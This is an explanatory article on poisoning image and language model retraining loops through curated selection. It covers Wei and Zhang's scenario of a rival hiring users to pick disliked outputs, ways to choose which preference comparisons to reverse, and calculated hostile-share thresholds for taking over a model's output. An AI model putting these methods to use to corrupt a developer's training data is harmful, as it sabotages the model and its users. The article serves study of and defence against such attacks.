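# Attacks on AI retraining loops through the selection of training data

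## How models come to be trained on their own selected outputs

Generative models are AI systems that learn from many examples to produce new text, images or other material. Developers increasingly train them on synthetic data, which is material produced by a model, and often keep only part of it. Users, paid raters or another model pick a preferred output from several, a step called curation. The process becomes a retraining loop when the next version of the model learns from the selected outputs and people then choose among its outputs.

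An attacker who controls part of the curation process can change how later versions of a model behave without touching the developer's code or stored data. Security researchers use the term data poisoning for changing a model's behaviour by tampering with what it learns from. In the familiar form, the attacker inserts false or altered items into a dataset. An attacker who controls curation can instead choose among the model's own outputs, without needing to add anything.

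### From four pictures to a training set

The image generator Midjourney is a simple example. In 2023 many of its users worked in a public channel on the chat platform Discord. When a user typed a description of a picture, called a prompt, Midjourney's bot posted four candidates. The user then chose one to upscale, or enlarge, and the bot posted the larger version too. For *JourneyDB* (2023), Sun, Pan and colleagues downloaded the channel's public history and assembled a dataset of 4,692,751 pictures with their prompts, for training and testing other models. The dataset includes only upscaled pictures, as Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), a theoretical study of such loops. It therefore excludes the three candidates that the user passed over.

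A model that learns from JourneyDB therefore learns from Midjourney's pictures as Midjourney's users filtered them. The full cycle runs as follows:

1. The current model produces several candidates for a prompt.
2. A selector picks one of them.
3. The developer, or an outsider, collects the picked outputs, sometimes together with other data.
4. The developer trains the next model on the collection, and that model produces the candidates for the next round.

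JourneyDB was the work of outside researchers, but Midjourney has also trained on its users' choices. In August 2022 its founder, David Holz, said in The Verge's *‘An engine for the imagination’* that an update had made the pictures look much better, and that the company had not done this by adding paintings: "we just used the user data based off what people liked making". It is less clear how much the upscaling click contributed. In April 2023 Jim Fan, an AI researcher outside the company, guessed that Midjourney was using these clicks as a training signal on a massive scale, because a user who enlarges one picture prefers it over the alternatives. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), a disclosure under Californian law, lists data from users, synthetic data and human "ratings, and preferences" among the training material, but does not mention clicks.

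Midjourney also asks users for votes directly. In its *V8 Rating Party!*, held before the release of version 8, users saw two pictures at a time and chose the more beautiful one. The pictures were deliberately plain, and some were bad, to help the system learn what the community wanted. According to Midjourney's *Version* page, version 8.1, released on April 30, 2026, can make large pictures directly and has no upscalers, so only earlier versions have the click to enlarge a picture. Choosing between pairs is still one of the ways users help calibrate a new release.

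Chat services collect similar material. According to Mistral's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*, the company trains on what users type into its Vibe assistant and on the model's answers, unless users opt out. The chat data that Anthropic may use to improve its Claude models includes the entire related conversation.

### A rule for how people choose

To work out what repeated selection does to a model, one needs a description of how selectors choose. Ferbach and colleagues use a standard one from the study of human choice, the Bradley-Terry rule in its version for more than two options. It has two ingredients. The candidate pool size, K, is the number of outputs that a selector sees side by side: four in the Discord channel, two in the rating party. The reward function, r, assigns each output x a number r(x) that expresses how strongly a given group of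 selectors favours it. The probability that a selector picks x from the pool is then

P(pick x) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x₁) + e^r(x₂) + … + e^r(x_K))

where e^r(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power r(x). One can think of e^r(x) as the weight of an output. Each candidate wins with a probability equal to its share of the total weight in the pool.

Under this rule, a worse output sometimes wins, but less often than a better one. If users prefer one answer to another 60 to 40, the ratio of the two weights is 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.41. In a pool with three of the worse answers, the better answer wins 1.5 times out of 4.5, or one time in three, compared with one in four under random selection. This mild preference would hardly matter in a single round.

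### What happens over many rounds

Ferbach and colleagues first consider a loop that trains on curated outputs and nothing else. They assume that the selectors keep the same reward function throughout and that each new model reproduces exactly the mix of outputs that the selectors picked. Write p(x) for the probability that the current model produces x. When K is very large, the next model produces x with probability

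p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

where E[e^r] is the average weight of the current model's outputs. The reason is that the total weight of a very large pool is almost exactly K times the average, so the luck of who else is in the pool no longer matters. An output with more than the average weight becomes more common, and one with less becomes rarer.

Take a model that gives two answers equally often, with honest users who favour the better one 60 to 40. Each round multiplies the odds of the better answer by 1.5. After five rounds the odds are about 7.6 to 1, or 88%, and after ten rounds about 58 to 1, or 98%. Smaller pools slow the process down, because many of them contain only one kind of answer and leave the selector nothing to decide. The full formula for finite K gives these shares for the better answer:

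| Rounds of retraining | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| 5 | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| 10 | 89% | 96% | 98% |

The speed of the change depends on how much the outputs differ in appeal. For very large K, the average weight rises in each round by its variance divided by its current value. In the example, the weights are 1.5 and 1, the average is 1.25 and the variance is 0.0625, so the first round raises the average by 0.05, to 1.30. For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by the highest weight among the initial model's possible outputs. The average keeps rising as long as some outputs please the selectors more than others, and it converges to the maximum as the variance falls to zero.

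The final model is the initial model restricted to its highest-reward outputs. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, and all other outputs disappear. The proof requires the initial model to produce some of these top outputs with a probability above zero, because selection in this theory can make a rare output common but cannot create a new one.

Retraining on selected outputs is closely related to preference tuning, which trains a model to make approved outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely. A widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each output x by e^(r(x)/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The retraining loop multiplies by e^r(x)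 in every round, so after t rounds it has multiplied by e^(t · r(x)), again with rescaling. The two expressions agree when β = 1/t. One round of selection therefore corresponds to a penalty weight of 1 and ten rounds to a weight of 0.1, so more rounds correspond to a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer who only collects users' favourite outputs and retrains on them is doing a form of preference tuning, even if nobody has written down a reward function or shown the model any rejected outputs.

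Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their generator had learned from its 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, and a classifier, a program that assigns images to classes, selected 2,500 of them using a reward that rose with the estimated probability that an image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds of retraining, the generator's output collapsed to images of airplanes.

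A second experiment is more informative because its reward was designed not to favour any class. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever that answer was. The ten classes still grew increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of image than others. Adding real photographs and giving them two-thirds of the weight in each round kept the classes roughly even, while the average reward rose for a time and then levelled off.

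This loss of variety resembles model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the decline in performance when developers train successive generations of models on more and more synthetic data. The best-known paper on it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that rare cases tend to disappear early, before the rest of the output becomes uniform. Researchers dispute how serious the problem is. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions of the term and object that many prominent studies unrealistically discard all earlier data after each round. Model collapse can happen without a selector, because variety can vanish by accident when each model learns from a limited random sample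 of its predecessor's outputs. Under curation, the selectors' preferences determine which kinds of output disappear.

The formula does not include truth, quality or the selectors' intentions. If selectors favour the worse answer 60 to 40, its share rises as shown in the table above. When both honest and hostile selectors take part, the result depends on each group's preferences and how many selections it makes.

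Later research has relaxed the assumption of a single, fixed preference. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) identifies curation for a single objective as the problem and proposes selecting by several different preferences. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences change along with the model. They find that a loop that trains only on curated data still ends with one dominant output, but which output dominates depends on which had the advantage at the start. If real users behave this way, an attacker who intervenes early may need less effort than one who intervenes late.

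### Where an attacker can enter

Votes are the most direct route. Midjourney invites its users to rate pictures and, according to its *Complete Tasks* page, gives the top 2,000 raters of the day an extra hour of fast computing time. Such a programme needs many raters whom the company does not know. An attacker can therefore take part with ordinary accounts, and a dishonest vote looks much like one that reflects unusual taste.

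Prompts determine what the candidates are about. Midjourney used random prompts from its community to make the pictures for the version 8 ratings, so users who had written prompts influenced what the raters saw. For an attacker, influencing the prompts can be as important as influencing the vote, because selection only promotes outputs that are in the pool, and a suitable prompt can produce an output that the model would otherwise almost never generate.

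In many loops, an automated judge selects the outputs. The judge is often a reward model, which learns from human choices to predict which output people would pick and then selects in their place. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of LAION-Aesthetics, a family of image datasets containing synthetic pictures selected by a reward model. That model had learned from ratings in an earlier collection, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. According to the collection's documentation, the raters were not a diverse group and came mostly from rich Western countries. This was not an attack, but it illustrates how the taste of a small group can influence every selection a judge makes. An attacker who corrupts the judge would have the same influence.

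The remaining route into training data is publication, which requires no account with the developer. The JourneyDB researchers copied pictures from a public channel, and LAION-5B, a large dataset of images from the web, already contained synthetic ones. People who post their favourite outputs where data collectors will find them are curating training data for the next model that uses it, which may be different from the model that made the outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyses groups of models that learn from each other's curated outputs. In such groups, the choices of one model's users can affect how well another model matches its own users' preferences.

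If an attacker plants items that make up 1% of a fixed dataset, they remain 1% however often the developer trains on it, and a developer who finds them can delete them. In a retraining loop with very large K, however, an output that starts at 1% and has the 1.5-to-1 advantage from the example reaches 37% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. Inspecting the training data also helps less in a loop, because every item is a genuine output of the developer's own model and only the frequencies have shifted. Deleting the hostile votes afterwards does not repair a model that has already learned from them and is now producing the next candidates.

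Honest selectors can reverse the damage in the same way. If they regain control and favour the better answer 60 to 40, the odds of the bad one fall by a third each round, so undoing ten hostile rounds of equal strength takes ten honest rounds. This works only while the better answer still appears among the candidates. A real service shows a limited number of outputs, so once an answer has become rare enough, selectors may never see it and so cannot pick it.

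## A rival company that pays users to pick the wrong images

In a real loop, both honest and hostile users would select the training data. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, worked out how this mixture affects a model and used the result to design attacks. Their attacker is a company that pays people to use a rival AI service and pick outputs that ordinary users would not want. The rival retrains on these picks together with the honest ones, and its model drifts away from what its customers like.

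The scenario is hypothetical. In their plain-language summary of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, the two researchers write that they "imagined" it, and they name no company that has tried it.

The attacker can obtain outputs from the rival's model as any customer can, but it does not see the rival's code, training data or users' votes. It shows several of these outputs to its own customers and records which one they choose. If a customer picks the second of three pictures, the attacker gains two comparisons, second over first and second over third. It uses many such comparisons to train a reward model of ordinary taste. Wei and Zhang assume that the two companies' users have the same distribution of preferences, so this reward model also describes the rival's honest users. The rival's model changes with every round, so the attacker has to keep collecting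 new outputs and comparisons.

### One round with a mixed crowd

The hostile share, φ, is the fraction of selections that the attacker makes. Honest users choose by the Bradley-Terry rule with their reward function r. The attacker's people follow the same rule with a different reward function, r'. For a very large candidate pool, Wei and Zhang show that the next model produces an output x with probability

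p_next(x) = p(x) · [ (1 − φ) · e^r(x) / E[e^r] + φ · e^r'(x) / E[e^r'] ]

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of two growth factors, one for each group. When φ = 0, only the rule for honest users remains.

The damage shows in E[e^r], the average weight that honest users give to the model's outputs. For a very large pool one can calculate exactly how much it changes in a round. Multiplying both sides of the rule by e^r(x) and adding up over all outputs gives the new average:

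(1 − φ) · E[(e^r)²] / E[e^r] + φ · E[e^r · e^r'] / E[e^r']

The variance of e^r is E[(e^r)²] − E[e^r]², and the covariance of e^r and e^r' is E[e^r · e^r'] − E[e^r] · E[e^r']. Subtracting the old average therefore leaves

change = (1 − φ) · Var(e^r) / E[e^r] + φ · Cov(e^r, e^r') / E[e^r']

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is positive if the attacker's people tend to favour the same outputs as honest users, and negative if they tend to favour the ones honest users dislike. The variance term can never be negative, so the average can fall only if the covariance is negative. People who click at random give every output the same weight, so their covariance with honest users' preferences is zero, and they can slow the improvement but not reverse it.

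A negative covariance is not enough to cause harm, however, because the honest users may still outweigh it. Take a model that produces two outputs equally often. Honest users give them weights of 3 and 1, and the attacker's people give them weights of 1 and 9. The average honest weight is 2 and its variance is 1. The average hostile weight is 5, and the covariance is (3 · 1 + 1 · 9)/2 − 2 · 5 = −4. The change in one round is then

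(1 − φ) · 1/2 + φ · (−4/5) = 0.5 − 1.3φ

which is negative only if φ exceeds about 38%.

| Hostile share (φ) | Share of the output that users prefer, after one round | Average honest weight (2.00 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 2.50 |
| 20% | 62% | 2.24 |
| 38% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 43% | 1.85 |

The attacker's users in this example choose much more consistently than the honest users, but they still need to make 38% of the selections before they do any damage. Even if they chose the disliked output every time they could, they would need a third. The size of the pool makes little difference, as the break-even share is also 38% for K = 2 and is 37% for K = 4. These figures apply to a single round, and the share an attacker needs in the long run has to be calculated separately.

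Wei and Zhang's main lemma gives lower and upper limits on the new average, for any K, rather than this exact formula. It derives them by replacing the averages in the denominators with the highest or lowest possible weights. For the example above, with a very large pool, the limits guarantee that the average rises if φ is below about 8% and falls if φ is above about 69%. Between these values, the lemma does not determine whether the average rises or falls.

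The researchers also conclude that a loop with positive covariance is robust, and that the average honest weight then converges to its maximum. This holds only if the covariance stays positive in every round, but it may change sign as the model's outputs change. Suppose there are three equally common outputs. Honest users give them weights of 4, 2 and 1, the paid users give them 2, 4 and 1, and each group makes half of the selections. At first the covariance is slightly positive (0.22) because both groups dislike the third output, and an operator who compared voters' tastes at this point would see mostly agreement. As the third output disappears, only the two that the groups disagree about remain, and the covariance falls to −1. The average honest weight rises from 2.33 towards 3 and never reaches the maximum of 4.

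In small pools, even the sign of the covariance is only a guide to whether the hostile picks raise or lower the average. For K = 2, the covariance can be slightly positive while the hostile picks still lower the average a little.

### Choosing which preferences to reverse

Votes cost the attacker money, and a crowd that reverses every ordinary preference would be easy to notice. Wei and Zhang therefore limit how many comparisons the attacker can reverse and ask which reversals do the most harm. The attacker takes honest comparisons from its own customers, reverses some of them and trains a second reward model on the altered set. It looks for the reversals that make the covariance between the two reward models as negative as possible. To keep the attack inconspicuous, it also applies a penalty that grows with the distance between the two models. The paid users then pick images according to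 the altered comparisons.

An exact solution is out of reach, since every possible set of reversals would require training a new reward model. The researchers propose several approximations:

- A gradient method treats each reversal as a matter of degree, estimates how small changes would affect the goal, and then reverses the comparisons that matter most.
- Two cheaper rules of thumb use only the honest reward model. One reverses the comparisons in which the two outputs differ most in reward, and the other reverses those that contain an output with an extreme reward.
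- A search tries many random sets of reversals and keeps those with the best trade-offs between harm and inconspicuousness. It takes far more computing time.

The researchers did not test the attack against any detection system, so it is unknown whether the penalty would hide it. They argue that filters for unusual votes could also remove the genuine preferences of minorities, which is a reason for operators to use such filters carefully. The two rules of thumb do not include the penalty.

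### What the attacks did to image generators

In their experiments, Wei and Zhang retrained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. They used CIFAR-10 and invented a preference in which users like the ten classes in the order of their label numbers. The reward falls by one per class, from 10 for an airplane (class 0) to 1 for a truck (class 9). A classifier with 92.79% accuracy labeled each picture. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and a reward model selected 25,000 of them to train the next version. The attacks reversed 20% of the preference pairs used to train the reward model.

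| Which comparisons the attacker reversed | Average reward after one round |
|---|---|
| None (honest selection) | 6.36 |
| Gradient method, attacker and target use different reward models | 5.65 |
| Gradient method, same kind of reward model | 5.60 |
| Pairs with the largest difference in reward | 5.60 |
| Pairs with the most extreme rewards | 5.56 |
| Search for the best trade-offs | 5.47 |

An even mix of the ten classes has an average reward of 5.5. If the generator started from about that mix, as seems likely from its training photographs, the attacks in the first round mostly cancelled the improvement that honest selection would have brought. Only the search pushed the average below 5.5.

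The attacker gained little from knowing what kind of reward model its target used. By these averages, one rule of thumb matched the better gradient result and the other beat it, although the accompanying discussion describes both rules as relatively weak. The differences are small, and the researchers don't report how much the averages vary between runs, so it would be premature to rank the methods.

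Over further rounds of honest selection, the generator produced more and more airplanes. Under the gradient attack, the average reward kept falling, and the model came to produce mainly horses, ships and trucks, the three least-liked classes. (The paper's text calls class 9 "frog", but class 9 is truck in both CIFAR-10 and the paper's own list of classes.) The pictures did not get noticeably worse, so an operator who checked only the quality of individual images could miss the attack.

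The results followed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The invented users again preferred classes with low label numbers, which are assigned alphabetically. Under attack, the generator made more images from classes 60 to 99, and the average reward fell from round to round. The labels are less reliable here because the classifier was right only 72.63% of the time.

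Reversing a random 20% of the comparisons did less harm than the gradient attack. In the main run, the average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, and the generator still made a reasonable number of airplanes and automobiles. In one of two further runs, the average rose in the later rounds, and in the other it gradually declined.

The effect of the attack depends heavily on which comparisons the attacker reverses. If all ten classes are equally common, exactly 20% of random pairs are six or more places apart in the users' ranking. An attacker who can reverse 20% of the comparisons can therefore reverse all of these. In the data used to train the reward model, airplanes then always lose to trucks, although they still beat birds. If the attacker instead reversed 20% of the comparisons at random, about four-fifths of those between airplanes and trucks would stay intact, so the correct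 order should survive in the data.

### Who did the selecting

According to the step-by-step outline in the appendix, the program trains two reward models in each round, one on the honest comparisons and one on the altered set, and then uses one of them to select the images. In an attack run, the corrupted reward model makes all the selections, so the hostile share φ in the theory's update rule is 100%, and r' is the reward function that this model learned from partly false data. The 20% in these experiments is the share of comparisons that the attacker altered, and honest opinion affects the selections only through the other 80%.

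The experiments therefore show how a corrupted judge can affect a generator. They do not test a mix of picks from paid and honest users, and they provide no evidence that a hostile crowd making 20% of the picks would turn a model towards the least-liked classes. For the two-output example above, the exact formula implies that a 20% share would only slow the improvement.

A second gap between the experiments and the scenario is that hired voters can vote only on the comparisons the service shows them, so a company that hires a fifth of its rival's voters cannot choose to change the most useful fifth of all votes. If the service assigns comparisons at random and the hired voters always vote against ordinary taste, they reverse about a fifth of the votes on every kind of comparison, which is what the random reversals simulate. The random runs are therefore the better guide to this kind of attack,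 and their results were mixed. Attackers who also write the prompts would be less constrained.

Wei and Zhang acknowledge that some paid users may not follow their instructions, and that the rival may leave some of these users' picks out of its training data. They account for this with a success rate, which limits how many reversals take effect. Their experiments assume this rate is known, but a real attacker would have to guess it. The attacker would also have trouble measuring its progress, because it could not easily tell whether a change in the rival's model came from the votes it paid for or from something else the rival did.

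The preferences are artificial too, since no person chose any of the images. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the invented rewards imply that users prefer an airplane to an automobile by 73 to 27, and to a truck by about 8,100 to 1. All users also share the same ranking. Real tastes are weaker and more varied, so it is harder to say which image would be the wrong one.

The results also don't follow the theoretical rule closely, even without an attack. Starting from an even mix of classes, one round of honest selection with these rewards should raise the average from 5.5 to about 7.0 in pools of two and to about 9.4 in very large pools. The measured value was 6.36, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its speed. Imperfect reward models, classifier errors and the retraining itself may have contributed to the gap.

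According to the researchers' plain-language summary, "even small, targeted manipulations can gradually misdirect a model". Their experiments support the claim that targeted manipulation can do this gradually, but the smallest attack they report reversed a fifth of all comparisons, which would be a large operation on a service with many voters.

### Whether real data helps

Developers often stabilise a retraining loop by adding human-made data in every round. Wei and Zhang mixed real CIFAR-10 photographs with images selected by the corrupted reward model. The generator's output moved towards the even mix of classes in the photographs, but not towards the classes users preferred. In another test, the model learned to place points in eight clusters on a plane, and the attacker reversed half of the comparisons. A large amount of real data again only returned the output to the original distribution.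 Wei and Zhang conclude that a limited amount of real data fails to defend against the attack.

That conclusion depends on what one expects of a defence. The photographs counteracted the drift to the least-liked classes. They could not produce a model that makes mostly airplanes, but they would also limit an honest loop, as they did in the experiment by Ferbach and colleagues. A fair test would compare an attacked loop with an honest one that uses the same amount of real data.

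The theoretical argument against real data is weaker than the experiment. Wei and Zhang prove that, in the long run, the average honest weight is at least

E_data[e^r] + φ · Cov_min / α

where E_data[e^r] is the average for the real data, α is the reference data share and Cov_min is the lowest covariance in any round. If the covariance is negative, this limit is below the starting value, and the researchers take this as a sign that real data is not sufficient. But a lower limit only rules out outcomes beneath it. It does not show that the average falls at all.

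In the two-output example, with φ = 20% and α = 50%, the limit is 2 + 0.2 · (−4)/0.5 = 0.4. This is uninformative, because the honest weights are 3 and 1, so their average can never be less than 1. For a very large pool, a round-by-round calculation shows that the average rises from 2 to about 2.18. The limit also depends on the scale of the attacker's weights. Multiplying them all by ten changes nobody's choices, since only the ratios matter, but it makes the covariance ten times as large and so changes the limit.

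Later research is more favourable to real data. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) studied how far a loop drifts when the reward of each output shifts by at most a small amount η. They prove that without reference data, even a tiny shift can completely replace the final output if some outputs are almost as popular as the best one. Such a loop keeps only the top outputs, and a small shift can lift a close second into first place. This suggests that an attacker who wants to promote a near-favourite has a much easier task than one who wants the least-liked output to win.

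With enough reference data the drift has a ceiling, however many rounds the loop runs. If α is greater than (K − 1)/K, the share of output that differs between the disturbed and the undisturbed model is at most

η · ρ / (4 · (1 − ρ)), where ρ = (1 − α) · K

The condition is demanding because the reference data has to make up more than half of the training material for pools of two, and more than three-quarters for pools of four. Meeting it is enough for the guarantee, but a loop with less reference data may also be stable.

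Suppose an attack involves two outputs and pools of two. Honest users favour the better output 75 to 25, paid users favour the worse one 90 to 10, and φ is 10%. When a pool contains both outputs, the mixed crowd picks the better one 68.5% of the time, as if everyone's rewards had shifted by 0.16. With α = 60%, the formula of Zhao and colleagues limits the drift to 16 percentage points, but the actual drift is much smaller. If the reference data contains both outputs equally often, the better one settles at 56% of the model's output under attack, compared with 58% without it. Even with φ = 50%, it settles at about 48%.

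This protection also gives honest users less of what they want, since without reference data or an attack the model would eventually produce the better output 100% of the time. A developer has to decide how much of the benefit of user feedback to give up.

Reference data can also help after an attack. In a 2026 paper, Wei, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a large enough share of it, a loop in which users' tastes change along with the model ends in the same state wherever it started. If the attacker stops, such a loop therefore returns to the state it would have reached without the attack. In their overview of the field, they summarize the role of real data in the 2025 study as "Improves robustness", which is more favorable than the study's own conclusion.

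### Later models with more than one selector

In *The Alignment Game* (2025), another follow-up paper, a model's owner and the public take turns selecting, each with their own reward function. Wei and Zhang do not include this selection by the owner, which could weaken the effect of hostile votes. *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, the study of models that learn from each other, does not consider sabotage, but its results imply that an attacker may damage its own model too if that model learns from the rival model's output.

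*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* is not about attacks, but it contains the missing experiment, in which two groups actually select side by side. The researchers retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for up to 25 rounds. Each group wanted a different class of image, and a random draw before every selection decided which group's preference applied. The researchers varied how often each group was chosen and measured the variety of the resulting images by their entropy, which is 0 if all images belong to one class, 0.69 if two classes are equally common and 2.30 if all ten are.

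| Share of selections made by the smaller group | Entropy of the classes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 1.10 |

The smaller group left almost no trace when its share was 30% or less. If only two classes remain, an entropy of 0.11 means that the rarer one makes up about 2% of the images, and the researchers say the output collapsed towards the dominant preference. At 40%, the output was clearly more varied. If the smaller group had been paid saboteurs with a favourite class of their own, they would have achieved very little with a fifth of the selections, whereas a fifth of the comparisons was enough to corrupt Wei and Zhang's reward model. The figures do not rise smoothly with the smaller group's share, so chance probably affected them to some extent. For these preferences, the tipping point is somewhere roughly between 30% and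 40%.

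## How large a share of the selection an attacker needs

Wei and Zhang's update rule describes one round of retraining. Applying it repeatedly shows how the loop ends, and in a simple case one can calculate exactly what share of the selections an attacker needs. The two-answer example below illustrates their rule but does not come from their paper.

### Pools of two

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, a good one and a bad one. An honest user who sees one of each picks the good answer with probability h, and an attacker always picks the bad one. Let b be the share of the bad answer in the model's current output. A pool of two then contains two bad answers with probability b² and one of each with probability 2b(1 − b). In a mixed pair, the bad answer wins with probability

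w = (1 − φ) · (1 − h) + φ

The first term comes from honest users who prefer the bad answer, and the second from the attackers. The share of the bad answer in the next model is therefore

b_next = b² + 2b(1 − b) · w = b + b(1 − b) · (2w − 1)

If w is above one half, the bad answer gains in every round and its share approaches 100%. If w is below one half, the share approaches zero. The current share affects the speed of the change but not its direction, so the result is all or nothing. Setting w to one half gives the takeover threshold, the hostile share above which the bad answer ends up as all of the model's output:

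φ = 1 − 1/(2h)

| How often honest users pick the good answer (h) | Takeover threshold for K = 2 |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 44.4% |

An attacker always needs less than half of the selections, because some honest users also pick the bad answer. In a close contest, the share needed is about twice the honest majority's lead over 50%. For example, if 52.5% of honest selections go to the good answer, the attacker needs about 5% of all selections.

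Careless voters lower the threshold too. If honest users prefer the good answer 90 to 10 but half of them click at random, h drops from 90% to 70%, and the threshold drops from 44% to 29%. An operator who pays for more votes without checking that people read the answers may therefore make an attack easier.

The threshold also applies to each question separately. Zhao and colleagues likewise extend their results for retraining loops to models that respond to prompts by treating each prompt as its own loop. Suppose 500 honest users vote on an obscure question in each round and favour the good answer 60 to 40. Slightly more than 100 hostile votes per round are then enough to make the bad answer win, even if the service collects millions of votes on other subjects.

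A takeover can still be slow. With h = 60% and a hostile share of one third, the bad answer wins 60% of mixed pairs. If it starts at 1% of the output, it passes 50% after 25 rounds and reaches about 90% after 35. With a hostile share of 20%, just above the threshold, it needs more than 100 rounds to pass 50%, which would give a developer who retrains once a month almost ten years to notice.

### Larger pools

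In a very large pool, both answers are always present. The attackers can then pick the bad answer every time, however rare it is, and their selections alone make up a share φ of the next model's output. Write g for the share of the good answer, which is 1 − b. Only honest users pick it, so

g_next = (1 − φ) · h · g / (h · g + (1 − h) · (1 − g))

The loop comes to rest when g_next equals g. Unless g is zero, this requires the denominator to equal (1 − φ) · h, and solving for the share of the bad answer gives

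b = φ · h / (2h − 1)

This share reaches 100% when φ = 2 − 1/h, twice the threshold for pools of two. With h = 60%, the attacker needs a third of the selections to take over, instead of a sixth.

Below the threshold, however, the bad answer no longer disappears. With φ = 10% and h = 60%, it settles at 30% of the output. Honest users then make 90% of the selections and pick the bad answer 22% of the time, which contributes 20 percentage points. The attackers contribute the other 10. The bad answer's share of the output is three times the attackers' share of the selections because the attackers keep supplying an answer that honest users dislike only mildly. If honest users preferred the good answer 90 to 10, the bad answer would settle at 11% with the same share of attackers.

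Real services lie between these two cases. When the bad answer is rare, a pool contains one copy of it with a probability of about K · b and almost never contains two. An attacker always picks this copy, and an honest user picks it with probability (1 − h)/((1 − h) + (K − 1) · h). The bad answer spreads if these selections together exceed its current share:

K · [φ + (1 − φ) · (1 − h)/((1 − h) + (K − 1) · h)] > 1

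This simplifies to φ > (2 − 1/h)/K. By the same calculation, a rare good answer dies out if φ > (1 − 1/K) · (2 − 1/h). For K = 2 the two conditions are identical, which is why small pools produce all-or-nothing results. For larger K, both answers survive when φ is between the two thresholds. The table gives the long-run share of the bad answer when h = 60%, assuming both answers occur at the start.

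| Hostile share (φ) | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 0% | 16% | 30% |
| 20% | 100% | 78% | 60% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Showing users more candidates thus makes it harder for an attacker to get the model to give only the wrong answer, but easier to get it to keep giving the wrong answer some of the time. Large pools are better for an operator who fears the first outcome. If even a few wrong answers are unacceptable, pairs are safer, as long as the attacker's share of the selection stays below the threshold.

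The last column applies only when the pool is quite large. In a simplified simulation with pools of 16 to 1,024 candidates, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* found that the results became almost indistinguishable from the infinite case at K = 256. People who compare two or four outputs on a screen choose from much smaller pools, but an automated judge could rank hundreds of candidates for each prompt.

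### Outputs the model never produces

Selection cannot create an output that the model never produces, and it takes time to amplify a rare one. Ferbach and colleagues show that one round always multiplies an output's share by less than K, the number of outputs in each pool. Even if attackers made every selection, an answer that the model gives one time in a million would need about 20 rounds with pools of two, or 10 with pools of four, to become the most common.

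The answer an attacker wants to promote must also appear among the model's outputs. If a developer generates 50,000 outputs in a round, a one-in-a-million answer has only about a 5% chance of appearing. An attacker who can only vote may therefore have to wait many rounds for it. An attacker who can also control the prompts, or get the answer into the training data another way, can avoid this wait.

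### Clean reference data

Now suppose that a fraction α of each round's training material is reference data that does not contain the bad answer at all. For pools of two, the update becomes

b_next = (1 − α) · [b + b(1 − b) · (2w − 1)]

The reference data dilutes the bad answer in every round, while the selection makes it grow. If the bad answer survives, its final share is

b = 1 − α / ((1 − α) · (2w − 1))

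and it dies out once α reaches 1 − 1/(2w). The following figures again use h = 60% and a hostile share of one third, so that the bad answer wins 60% of mixed pairs.

| Reference data share (α) | Final share of the bad answer, K = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 15% | 12% |
| 16.7% or more | 0% |

A fairly small amount of reference data is enough to stop this attack, even though attackers make a third of the selections, twice the share they need for a takeover without reference data. Larger pools require more. With K = 4, the bad answer still makes up about 63% of the output when the share of reference data is 10%, and removing the bad answer takes 45%. In very large pools, if attackers can always find the bad answer, it makes up at least (1 − α) · φ of the output, so no amount of reference data short of 100% eliminates it.

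The reference data has to be very clean. Suppose α is 16.7%, just enough to remove the bad answer in the table, but 1% of the reference data consists of that answer. Each round then adds more of the bad answer, the loop amplifies it, and it settles at 10% of the model's output. Text or images collected from the web could easily contain such traces. In Wei and Zhang's test with real photographs, the reference data included every class that the attack promoted, so adding this data could not have removed those classes.

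Clean data also has a drawback in this example, because it contains only the good answer. That is fine if one answer is correct and the other is false, but on questions of taste, the developer who chooses the data decides which minority preferences survive.

### How much reference data is always enough

The two-answer example is a special case of the loops Zhao and colleagues study, which can have any number of outputs and raters whose choices vary at random around a shared preference. The example shows why a loop without reference data is so sensitive to small changes in the rewards. When honest users favour the good answer 52.5 to 47.5, the two rewards differ by only 0.10, so raising the bad answer's reward by slightly more than that reverses the outcome.

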